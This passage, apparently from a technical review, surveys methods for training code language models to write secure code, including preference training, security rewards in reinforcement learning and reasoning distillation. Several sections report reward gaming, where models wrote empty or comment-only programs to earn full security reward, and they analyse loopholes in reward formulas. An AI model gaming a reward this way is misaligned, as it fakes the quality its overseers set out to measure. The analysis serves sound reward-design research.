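Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks per weakness class, grouped similar ones and kept the 2,000 most varied, for about $5 per class. The tasks yielded an average of 309 flagged programs for each combination of language and class, compared with 12 for the original exercises.

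In the second step, the model that ProSec is meant to improve answers each task several times, and a static analyser checks the answers. When the analyser flags an answer, the model receives its own code and the analyser's finding, then writes several repairs. ProSec keeps the repairs that the analyser does not flag. The flagged program becomes the rejected answer and the repair becomes the preferred one. This works because a model can often fix a flaw when told about it, even if it introduced that flaw when given only the task.

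Using any unflagged answer as the preferred one would be simpler, but such an answer may just avoid the problem. Asked for a program that lists the files in a directory, a model might write a fixed command for a folder called `example`. No attacker can exploit that, but it doesn't teach the model how to handle a directory name that a user supplies. The ProSec paper's example of a proper repair passes a list to Python's `os.system`, which accepts only text, so the repaired line would crash. ProSec checks repairs for syntax errors and alerts but doesn't run them, so a mistake like this could pass.

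The third step adds pairs that preserve normal behaviour. A model trained only on security pairs may learn to neutralise text everywhere, including in command-line programs that should print it unchanged. ProSec therefore reverses the preference for the ordinary exercise:

| Purpose | Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Web application that displays the user's text | Neutralises the text first | Displays the text as it is |
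| Normal behaviour | Command-line program that prints the user's text | Prints the text as it is | Neutralises the text first |

Xu and colleagues chose among these extra pairs by first training the model on the security pairs alone, as a trial, and saving it every 100 steps. They favoured the ordinary answers whose probability fell most consistently as the probability of the related repair rose, because security training was displacing those answers.

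The final dataset has about 10,000 pairs, seven times as many entries as SafeCoder's by the researchers' count. They trained with LoRA on two graphics processors. Instead of DPO they used SimPO, a 2024 variant that needs no reference model:

Loss = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log P(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) · log P(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Dividing by the lengths |y⁺| and |y⁻| keeps long programs from scoring worse just because they have more tokens. The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's.

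The test used 694 tasks from Meta's benchmark *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023). The table shows the share of generated programs that the analyser flagged. For two models, the researchers also ran the same kind of preference training on SafeCoder's pairs.

| Model | Original | Trained on SafeCoder's pairs | Trained on ProSec's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% |
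| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.1% | – | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.0% | – | 39.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 52.6% | – | 45.4% |

After SafeCoder's original instruction tuning, 42.9% of CodeLlama's programs were flagged. Having more data explains only part of ProSec's advantage. In a smaller test with Phi-3-mini, 40.8% of the original model's programs were flagged. Training on SafeCoder's pairs reduced this to 33.1%, training on the same number of ProSec pairs reduced it to 28.9%, and training on the full ProSec set reduced it to 25.0%. Scores on ordinary programming problems mostly held steady or improved, though Phi-4-mini's fell by about a point.

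Without enough pairs for normal behaviour, the model lost much of its ability to solve ordinary problems. With 10% of the candidates included, it solved 15.3% of these problems, compared with 42.8% before training, although the analyser flagged only 5.9% of its programs. With 70% included, it solved 45.1% and the analyser flagged 25.6%. The choice of loss function also affected security. On the same pairs, DPO reduced the flagged share from 40.8% to 34.7% and SimPO reduced it to 25.4%, although the researchers had tuned the settings extensively only for SimPO.

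A model can match these results without preference training by repeatedly revising its code in response to the analyser. When the untrained Phi-3-mini could make up to five revisions, 26.3% of its programs still had a flaw, and with up to ten, 19.4% did. But every request then needs an analyser and possibly several more answers, which is slow for a tool that suggests code as somebody types.

### Confining the loss to the changed tokens

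DPO and SimPO compare whole programs, though a repair may alter only one call. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes DPO as a blunt instrument for flaws this localised. Localized preference optimisation (LPO), from Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, adds the token masks familiar from SVEN and SafeCoder to SimPO. With the same mask mₜ, the loss is

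Δ = (β / |y⁺|) · ∑ₜ mₜ · log P(y⁺ₜ | …) − (β / |y⁻|) · ∑ₜ mₜ · log P(y⁻ₜ | …)

Loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α · ∑ₜ (1 − mₜ) · log P(y⁺ₜ | …)

The first term applies the preference only to the changed tokens. The second keeps the model writing working code by adding the ordinary training loss on the rest of the secure program, weighted by α = 0.05.

GPT-4o, not the target model, wrote the insecure and secure versions of each Python program in this dataset, called DiSCo. It worked from 534 documented security issues and 75 libraries that programmers often misuse. It also explained each flaw and its repair, and the trained model produces an explanation of this kind before its code. The 9,987 pairs cover 431 weakness classes. On average, the mask selects 15.6% of the tokens in the insecure programs and 26.1% in the secure ones.

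Saqib and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the explanations and secure programs, and then applied LPO. They tested StarCoder2-7B on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks, and counted a program as insecure if CodeQL or another analyser, Bandit, found any weakness.

| Training on DiSCo | Programs with a flagged weakness | Ordinary problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
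| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the second term | 8.0% | 27.4% |

DPO and SimPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, but LPO, the masked version, removed almost two thirds of the remaining flagged programs. Across four models and four security tests, LPO did best in 15 of 16 cases. However, it sometimes made models worse at ordinary problems. Mistral-7B solved 37.1% of them after supervised fine-tuning and only 28.7% after LPO. When Saqib and colleagues left out the second term, they also saw models write incoherent code or code that Python could not parse, which an analyser does not flag.

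SimPO's failure here is hard to reconcile with its success in ProSec. One possible reason is that these models had already trained on the same secure programs, so they had little left to learn from comparing whole answers. Another is that ProSec's rejected answers are programs the target model tends to write, whereas the rejected answers here came from GPT-4o, and lowering their probability may have little effect on what the model writes.

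### Tree-like self-play

Tree-like self-play also narrows the comparison, but it gets its rejected answers from the target model. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats writing a program as following a path through a tree. The prompt is the root, each token after it is a choice of branch, and a finished program is a complete path.

Their method starts from secure programs, including 1,353 C and C++ functions. A language model reads each function and marks its risk nodes, the lines where a careless programmer could have introduced a weakness. Two security experts checked a sample of 15%, and the automatic marks agreed closely with theirs. At each risk node, the method cuts the program off just before the marked line and lets a frozen copy of the target model continue from there. In a function that copies text into a buffer, the two paths might divide like this:

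```c
strncpy(dest, src, sizeof(dest) - 1);   // secure program
strcpy(dest, src);                      // the model's continuation
```

The second line copies the whole source even if it is larger than the destination. Training then applies the DPO loss, with the secure program as y⁺, the branch as y⁻ and the frozen copy as the reference model, and averages the loss over the program's risk nodes. Both programs are identical before the cut, so the terms for that code cancel and only the code after it contributes to the loss. After each round, the newly trained model replaces the frozen copy and writes the next set of branches.

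This procedure does not check that a branch is insecure. If the model continues with a different but equally safe line, training still makes that line less likely. This should happen more often as the model improves, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the branches become less useful in later rounds.

For Python, CodeLlama-7B was trained on SafeCoder's data and tested on SecurityEval with CodeQL. The share of programs that passed was 55.0% for the original model, 57.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 75.8% after tree-like self-play, with almost no change on HumanEval. Self-play without risk nodes reached 69.6%, so much of the gain came from training against the model's own output and the rest from choosing where to branch. SafeCoder reached 73.7%, a difference of two or three of the 121 tasks, which is too small to establish that tree-like self-play is better.

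The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is sharper for models trained on the C and C++ functions. Here a language model counted the vulnerabilities.

| Model | Vulnerabilities: original | Supervised | Tree-like self-play | HumanEval: original | Supervised | Tree-like self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 115 | 110 | 94 | 34.5% | 32.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 106 | 140 | 57 | 51.6% | 74.3% | 58.9% |
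| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 93 | 107 | 41 | 49.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the Qwen models much better at ordinary problems but less secure. Tree-like self-play roughly halved their vulnerabilities, with a smaller gain in ordinary skill. It is unclear which test the vulnerability counts come from, because the paper presents them as results in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby but gives identical CodeLlama figures for its C and C++ test.

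The method works best when the mistake and its consequence are on the same line. Compared with self-play without risk nodes, it cut unchecked return values from 12 to 0 and cross-site scripting from 36 to 16. But use-after-free errors, in which a program releases memory and uses it again much later, rose from 3 to 7.

### What the detector misses

ProSec's formal description treats the static analyser as an oracle, so code without an alert counts as secure. If the analyser has no rule for a flaw, a program containing only that flaw never becomes a rejected answer. The flaw can also appear in a preferred answer, because a repair qualifies once the analyser no longer flags it. Training then makes the model more likely to write that flaw.

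How much an analyser misses depends heavily on the code. The CyberSecEval team labelled 50 completions per language by hand and found that their detector caught 79% of the insecure ones. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested two other analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on programs that worked but were insecure. The analysers caught 80% to 94% of these programs on RiskyPy, a benchmark whose tasks were chosen to set off analysers, but only 4.2% to 5.6% on SecEvalPlus, which runs security tests. False alarms were also common. On RiskyPy, between 39% and 52% of the working programs with an alert were judged safe. Lunghi and colleagues studied alerts as guidance while a model writes code, but in preference training the same errors would leave most of SecEvalPlus's flaws out of the data and label some safe programs as rejected answers.

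Testing a model with the same analyser that guided its training tends to overstate the security gain. In Lunghi and colleagues' RiskyPy experiments, analyser guidance significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge found a significant security gain in only two. ProSec's analyser and test tasks both came from earlier work on CyberSecEval. When Wu, Du and colleagues retested ProSec, CodeLlama's share of safe programs rose from 64.5% to 77.0% on CyberSecEval but fell from 23.5% to 16.0% on CWEval, which tests programs by running them. The model's functional score on CWEval also fell, so broken programs may explain part of the drop in safe programs.

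LPO and tree-like self-play depend less on an analyser's rules to build their pairs, because a language model supplies or locates the flaws. GPT-4o can write an example of any weakness that somebody has described, even if CodeQL can't find it. Its repairs are less dependable. The analysers flagged 37.4% of DiSCo's supposedly secure programs at first, and 12.7% after a round of corrections. In tree-like self-play, the annotating model assigns no risk node to a danger it doesn't recognise, and Chen and colleagues warn that the method could miss novel vulnerabilities this way.

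ProSec cannot produce preference pairs for a new weakness class until someone writes an analyser rule for it. Wu, Du and colleagues replace those rules with a reward model that is trained on known vulnerabilities and scores generated code during reinforcement learning.

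## Reinforcement learning with a security reward

Preference training mostly uses pairs of answers that exist before training begins, while in reinforcement learning the model produces new examples as it trains. The model writes several programs for a task, a scoring system gives each program a number called the reward, and a training step makes high-scoring programs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The updated model then writes the next batch. Developers need a way to score how secure a program is, but they don't have to supply secure answers themselves. The results depend heavily on how programs are scored, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

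### Group relative policy optimisation

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 for mathematical problems. Several of the systems below use it, as does PurpCode, a model trained to reason about security that the next section covers. For each task, the model writes a group of G programs, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of program i is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

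Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over all programs i and their tokens t:

min( ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

Here ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the version that wrote the program. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the program, and a negative one lowers it. The clip function limits the size of the change. With ε = 0.2, for example, once the probability of a token in a program with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. Many implementations also subtract a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

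An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the same clipping but trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computing time.

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to security. It gives a coding agent a reward of 1 if its change to a project passes both functional and security tests, 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests, and −0.5 if it fails both. A change that cannot be applied scores below −0.5. The groups in this table are invented, and their advantages are calculated from the formula.

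| Group of four programs | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One secure, two working but insecure, one broken | 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.15, 0.23, 0.23, −1.61 |
| One secure, three working but insecure | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Four working but insecure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | None (no differences) |

The same insecure program becomes more likely in the first group and less likely in the second. The model learns nothing from the third group, which SecureVibe discards. A model that never writes a secure program for a task therefore cannot learn to write one from that task.

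### Static analysers as the reward

A static analyser can supply the security reward without anyone writing security tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues built one for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). Like CodeQL, it checks whether a user's input can reach a dangerous operation without a safeguard. The reward is 1 if the analyser raises no alerts about a program and 0 otherwise.

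In early experiments with this reward alone, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. This output contains no flaws, so it earned the full reward. This is reward gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the score goes up but the quality it was meant to measure does not. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, lists trivial code from reinforcement learning among the ways models game a single automated score.

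Yao and colleagues therefore used a weighted average of the security reward and the share of functional tests passed, and gave −1 to programs that did not run. They compared the possible rewards on 85 database tasks, using a Qwen2.5-Coder model with seven billion parameters.

| Reward used in training | Passed functional tests | No security alert | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
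| Functional tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Security only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on functional tests alone almost eliminated the model's existing tendency to write secure code. Insecure queries pass those tests, so the reward did not penalize them. This result also matters outside security training, where developers commonly use functional tests as the reward for code models.

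The same analyser graded the test, so the 100% may overstate the gain, as with ProSec. A later section covers evidence that such training can hide flaws from an analyser instead of removing them.

Analysers cover only some weakness classes and languages, and Wu, Du and colleagues list two further problems with using them as rewards. Thorough analysers such as CodeQL may run many rules on each program, which is slow when a training step involves thousands of programs. Many analysers also need code that compiles, especially in C and C++, but coding tasks often involve writing only a single function. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL caught 34% of the insecure cases in CWEval and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones.

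An analyser reward also requires tasks on which the model sometimes makes security mistakes. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small model on competitive programming problems, which ask for a program that reads input and prints an answer. Their reward gives functionality a weight of 0.6 and security, measured with the analyser Bandit, a weight of 0.4. They evaluated each version of the model on 20 problems. Bandit found no security issues in any program, including those from the model before reinforcement learning, so the study could not show a security gain. A security score that is the same for every program also gives the model nothing to learn from during training.

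SecureCodeRL's main contribution is partial credit for code that doesn't work yet. The functional score is 0.2 for valid syntax, rises to 0.4 if the program runs without an error and to 0.6 if it prints anything, and the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of the problems, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, but only one of its 20 programs passed any tests. Partial credit can also give a high reward to a program that does very little. A harmless program that prints one word and stops earns 0.6 × 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security, a total of 0.76 out of 1.

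### Running attacks

Another way to score a program is to attack it. This requires a program that runs, an isolated environment to run it in, and an attack that works on insecure versions but not on secure ones. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a language model writes such attacks for web applications. It tries each attack on a program, then changes the program to make it secure or insecure and checks that the attack's result changes too. The system discards any change that breaks the functional tests. Some attacks count as successful if they retrieve a random string that the system has hidden on the server, which a script can check.

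*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports that rewards based on running the code nearly doubled training time for ordinary language models. Tests can also accept wrong answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 runs from a coding agent's training data. In 19.4% of them, the agent's change passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix in a situation that the task described. Having a language model write more tests doesn't easily solve this, because the official fix failed 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to close such gaps.

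Successful runs may also be rare. During SecureVibe's reinforcement learning, about 30% of runs earned the full reward when the agent built a web application from scratch, compared with 15% when it added a feature to an existing project. No run succeeded for one vulnerability class, unsafe file uploads. The gains from reinforcement learning were small. On new applications, the share of results that were both secure and correct rose from 18.5% to 32.2% with supervised fine-tuning, then to 33.9% with reinforcement learning. On existing projects, it fell from 13.3% to 12.7%, then rose to 14.0%.

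Wang, Peng and colleagues also tried a method that does not need successful runs. A second copy of the model receives a hint about the vulnerability, and training moves the first copy's token probabilities towards those of the second. This method reached 15.3% on existing projects, slightly better than reinforcement learning.

FALCON, a system by Le and colleagues, generates its attacks automatically. A language model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile input, and a sandbox records the result. Crash checks and 21 hand-written detectors then look for evidence that a weakness was exploited, such as an injected command that ran. The system also has to check the attack scripts, because a script can cause the damage itself and make secure code look vulnerable. When Le and colleagues used FALCON with coding agents, it rejected 11.4% of the scripts for such reasons.

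On CWEval's own attacks, the crash checks and detectors recognised 97% of the successful ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless results. That is far better than CodeQL's result, but the test doesn't measure whether FALCON can find the right attack. In training, a program receives the full security reward unless an attack demonstrably succeeds, so a flaw that no script triggers doesn't lower the reward. Le and colleagues prepared the attacks in advance and reused them, and they warn that a model may learn to withstand only those.

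They compared this reward with Yao and colleagues' analyser and with *SecCodePRM* (2026), a learned reward model that scores code step by step, including unfinished code. All versions used GRPO and gave functional tests half the weight. The table shows the secure-and-correct rate on tests that none of the rewards used.

| Security reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
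| Learned model (SecCodePRM) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Executed attacks (FALCON) | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Analyser and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks and analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and learned model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily, but with the analyser or SecCodePRM alone, the 3B model's secure-and-correct rate eventually fell while its reward was still rising. Averaging those two rewards did not help, but adding executed attacks to either one did. The test somewhat favours FALCON because both judge code by running it. Yao and colleagues had found the opposite when they replaced their analyser with security tests. Their 7B model's secure-and-correct rate was 61.6% with the analyser and 31.7% with the tests, but the analyser also graded both versions.

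### SecCoderX

SecCoderX, which Wu, Du and colleagues released in February 2026, uses a learned reward model. Such a model can score a single function that does not compile and has no tests, but it needs many labelled training examples.

The tasks start from PrimeVul and R2Vul, two collections of real vulnerable code that are labelled by weakness class but have no task descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests several kinds of software in which each piece of code might occur. A routine that assembles a database query from text, for example, might belong to a login service, an administration page or a reporting tool. The system picks a programming language at random, and a language model writes a task, set in that software, whose natural solution is likely to contain the weakness. With up to 1,000 tasks per class, this produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 weakness classes and five languages: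 C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python.

The reward model is based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 37,000 labelled examples with explanations written by GPT-4.1. Each explanation describes what the code does, lists weaknesses it might contain and checks for each one. Fine-tuning without the explanations made the model worse at detecting weaknesses than the original Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning with the explanations, the researchers trained the model further with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

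Functional tests for 24,000 varied tasks would have been too expensive. SecCoderX instead compares each new program with a reference, the answer that the same code model gave before security training. The reward has four parts:

- **Vulnerability:** 2 if the reward model judges the program secure, otherwise 0.
- **Length:** 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the reference, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if the difference is larger.
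- **Syntax tree:** a number from 0 to 1. A syntax tree represents how a program's statements and expressions are nested. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the new program, ignoring names.
- **Format:** 1 if the answer presents the code in a marked block, otherwise 0.

The total is

r = format + vulnerability + length + vulnerability · length · (1 + tree)

The limits on length are uneven because a security repair usually adds code. The last term gives a large bonus to programs that are both secure and similar to the reference.

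Suppose the task is to remove an address from a mailing list, and the reference is a 20-line function with an SQL injection flaw. An empty function contains no database command, so the reward model should classify it as secure and give it a score of 2, the same as a proper repair. But the empty function has only two lines, so it is 90% shorter than the reference. The programs and tree scores in this table are invented.

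| Program | Lines | Format | Vulnerability | Length | Tree | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, with the flaw | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Proper repair | 22 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Empty function | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −3.0 |
| Empty function with 18 lines of comments | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6.0 |

The formula counts the length reward twice, first as −2 and then as −4 in the last term, so the empty function scores well below the insecure original. The last row shows a possible loophole. If the formula's plain line count includes comments, an empty function padded with them scores three times as much as working code with a flaw. The published results give no sign that models found this loophole, since their functional scores hardly fell, but the reward doesn't directly check that a program works.

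### What SecCoderX gained

Wu and colleagues measured the effective safety rate, which is the average of the programs' functional scores, from 0 to 1, with every insecure program scored as 0. Unlike the secure-and-correct rate, it gives partial credit to a secure program that passes only some of its functional tests. The table shows the average of the results on CyberSecEval and CWEval.

| Model | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
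|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

Relative to the original models, SecCoderX improved the rate by roughly 10% (only 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points), while the earlier methods lowered it by 14% to 54%. The comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is also unfair to ProSec, which is meant to train a model on its own mistakes, because the researchers used pairs that ProSec had generated for CodeLlama.

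Most of the gain was on CyberSecEval, which uses an analyser to assess security and Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess functionality. On CWEval, which runs the programs, the effective safety rate rose by 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 1.4 points for the 7B model, and fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama. CWEval has only 119 tasks, so a change of one or two points could easily be chance. The evidence that security training did little damage to general coding ability is more convincing. All three models solved slightly more HumanEval+ problems at the first attempt after training than before, even though the training data contained no ordinary programming exercises.

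The researchers also removed parts of the reward one at a time, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The effective safety rate fell by 2.6 points without the vulnerability reward and by 2.3 points without the length reward. Removing the syntax-tree reward raised the rate by 0.5 points, as the share of safe programs increased but functionality fell by 5.6 points. The syntax-tree reward therefore mainly keeps the program close to one that worked, but makes it somewhat less secure.

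### How far to trust the reward model

Across four detection benchmarks, the reward model's precision averaged 59%, so about four in ten of the programs it flagged were not vulnerable. It found 81% of the vulnerable programs. It did slightly better overall than GPT-4.1, so the low precision partly reflects how hard the problem is.

On PrimeVul, precision was only 50%. If half of the 870 functions were vulnerable, as they would be in matched pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, then the model flagged about 80% of both the vulnerable and the secure functions, and its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. The short programs written during training may be easier to judge than PrimeVul's functions, which come from large C and C++ projects, but precision was only 57% on ProSec's generated programs.

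A noisy reward can work if its errors are random, because random errors, unlike consistent ones, tend to cancel out over thousands of programs. If the reward model regularly mistakes a safe coding pattern for a flaw, training will discourage that pattern, and training won't discourage a flaw that the reward model regularly overlooks.

The reward model also receives the weakness class that the task was designed to provoke. Without this information, its average precision dropped to 54%. But it checks only for that class, so SecCoderX cannot reward a model for avoiding a class that nobody listed. For example, a program for an SQL injection task could handle the database correctly but let any visitor read private files, and still receive the full vulnerability reward.

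### Rewards for individual tokens

Like DPO, GRPO trains on feedback about whole programs. As Chen and colleagues point out, a low score doesn't show which token caused the vulnerability, so the model can only learn this from many programs that also differ in other ways.

In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) score tokens separately. Their data pipeline, Vul2Safe, has the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 repair real vulnerable code over several rounds, then checks the repairs with CodeQL and a manual review of a sample. It also writes prompts that might lead a programmer to make the original mistake. The resulting dataset, PrimeVul+, contains 2,500 tasks from 14 weakness classes. Their two-stage method, SRCode, first trains the model to detect and repair vulnerabilities through supervised fine-tuning, then to write secure code through reinforcement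 learning.

After the model writes a program of L tokens, a teacher model marks the tokens that implement a security measure, such as a check on a buffer's size. It also decides whether the program is vulnerable. Each token then receives

r(token) = r₀ + (α if the teacher marked it) + (r_global / L if the program is vulnerable)

where r₀ comes from an ordinary reward model, α is a fixed bonus, and r_global is a negative number that depends on how many flaws there are and how serious they are. The bonus goes to particular tokens, while the penalty is still spread evenly over the program.

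SRCode uses PPO, whose second network V estimates the reward still to come at each point in the program. The advantage of token j is

δⱼ = rⱼ + γ · V(after token j) − V(before token j)

Aⱼ = δⱼ + γλ · δⱼ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δⱼ₊₂ + …

The value δⱼ is positive when a token turns out better than V predicted. The constants γ and λ, both between 0 and 1, determine how much credit a token gets for what comes later. A size check therefore gets its bonus directly, and the tokens before it get some of the credit.

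The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different parts of the method. The CWEval column gives the rate of code that is both secure and correct in C and C++, and the other two columns give security rates.

| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
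| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary PPO made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on all three tests, so the benefit of reinforcement learning here came entirely from the token rewards. The CWEval scores look like multiples of 1/52, so the last two rows would differ by about four tasks. The agreement of all three benchmarks is better evidence than that gap alone. The training did not reduce general programming ability, as the model's score on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, rose from 65.9% to 69.5%.

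A model might also game token rewards by adding redundant checks, because the formula doesn't cap the total bonus. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the training depends on the teacher's security knowledge, a more basic limit similar to the one in tree-like self-play.

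## Training models to reason about security before writing

Most of the methods described so far train a model on programs alone. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Some models learn to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and others through fine-tuning on another model's traces. The model then predicts the program partly from its trace, so if it has written that a username could contain a script, it is more likely to write code that neutralises the script.

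### Knowledge that models don't use

Reasoning alone does not make code secure. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, three of them reasoning models, by having them write small web-server applications and then attacking the applications that worked. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working applications. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote working code that withstood the attacks for only 35% of the tasks.

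Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models write insecure code. *SoK*, a survey from June 2026, tested current models on 6,382 questions about secure-coding principles. The models scored far above chance but often failed to apply the same principles when writing code.

Wang and colleagues, whose SecPI method was mentioned in the first section, measured how often a model considers security. They searched QwQ 32B's reasoning traces on CWEval, where every task has a possible flaw, for 17 words such as "attack", "secure" and "validation". Only 45.5% of the traces contained any of them. A general request for secure code raised this to 67.7%, and telling the model to start by identifying possible weakness classes raised it to 99.8%.

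A model can also notice a danger and dismiss it. One task was to write a C function that reads a named file from a given folder. In its reasoning trace, QwQ notes that a name like `../something` would lead outside the folder, decides that checking the name is perhaps the caller's job, and then writes vulnerable code. Wang and colleagues say this trace does not consider path traversal at all, but the full text they published includes the remark about `../something`.

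### How SecPI works

SecPI, released in April 2026, trains a reasoning model to look for weaknesses without being asked. It has three steps.

First, a language model goes through an ordinary coding dataset and lists the weakness classes that a solution to each task might contain. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of KodCode, a set of about 487,000 synthetic problems, and kept the 1,327 tasks for which the model listed at least one class. All are in Python, and most are easy. They cover 78 classes by the paper's main count and 100 by its appendix. Uncontrolled recursion and path traversal are the most common.

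Second, a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, solves each task with a structured security prompt. The prompt asks the model to identify possible weakness classes, write working code, and then make sure the code contains none of them. The prompt doesn't name the classes found in the first step.

Third, the student model trains on the teacher's traces and programs, but with the security prompt removed:

Teacher's output: (trace, program) drawn from P_teacher( · | task + security prompt)

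Student's loss = −log P_student(trace, program | task)

The student therefore learns to reason about security when given only the task, which the teacher did only when asked. Wang and colleagues used one trace per task and kept every trace, leaving the selection of better ones to future work. Creating the data and training a model with 32 billion weights cost less than $100 in total.

In the C version of the greeting page task from the first section, for example, QwQ before SecPI training spends most of its trace counting how many characters the message needs. After the training, the model begins in much the same way and drafts the same vulnerable function. It then goes through possible weakness classes, returns to the statement that the message will appear on a web page, identifies cross-site scripting and rewrites the code.

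```c
snprintf(result, total_length, "Welcome, %s!", username);  // before SecPI
snprintf(message, total_len, "Welcome, %s!", escaped);     // after SecPI
```

Here `escaped` is a copy of the name with `&lt;` in place of `<` and similar replacements for four other characters. A browser displays these as text, so a script hidden in the name doesn't run.

A model can identify the right danger and still write a flawed defence. In the file-reading task, the trained model rejects names that contain slashes, works out the file's full path and checks that it begins with the folder's path. If the permitted folder is `/home/user/data`, this check also accepts files in `/home/user/dataset`. The model considers this pair in its reasoning trace but wrongly concludes that the check would catch the problem. An attacker would need a link inside the permitted folder to exploit the mistake, so the new code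 is still much safer than the old.

### What SecPI gained

The table shows the secure-and-correct rate on CWEval. The last three models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model | No security prompt | General reminder | Structured prompt | After SecPI, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 32B (distilled) | 46.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
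| Qwen 14B (distilled) | 29.6% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 70B (distilled) | 40.8% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

All four models improved, but QwQ got most of its 14-point gain from the structured prompt alone. A coding tool could add that prompt to every request automatically, so the benefit of training QwQ is arguably only 1.5 points on this test. For the distilled Qwen 32B, training raised the score by 6 points more than the prompt did.

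Security improved more than these figures suggest, because fewer programs worked after training. The share of QwQ's working programs that were secure rose from 57.5% to 87.5%. Dividing the secure-and-correct rate by this share implies that about 84% of its programs worked before training and 71% after. By the same calculation, the share of programs that worked fell by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points for the other models.

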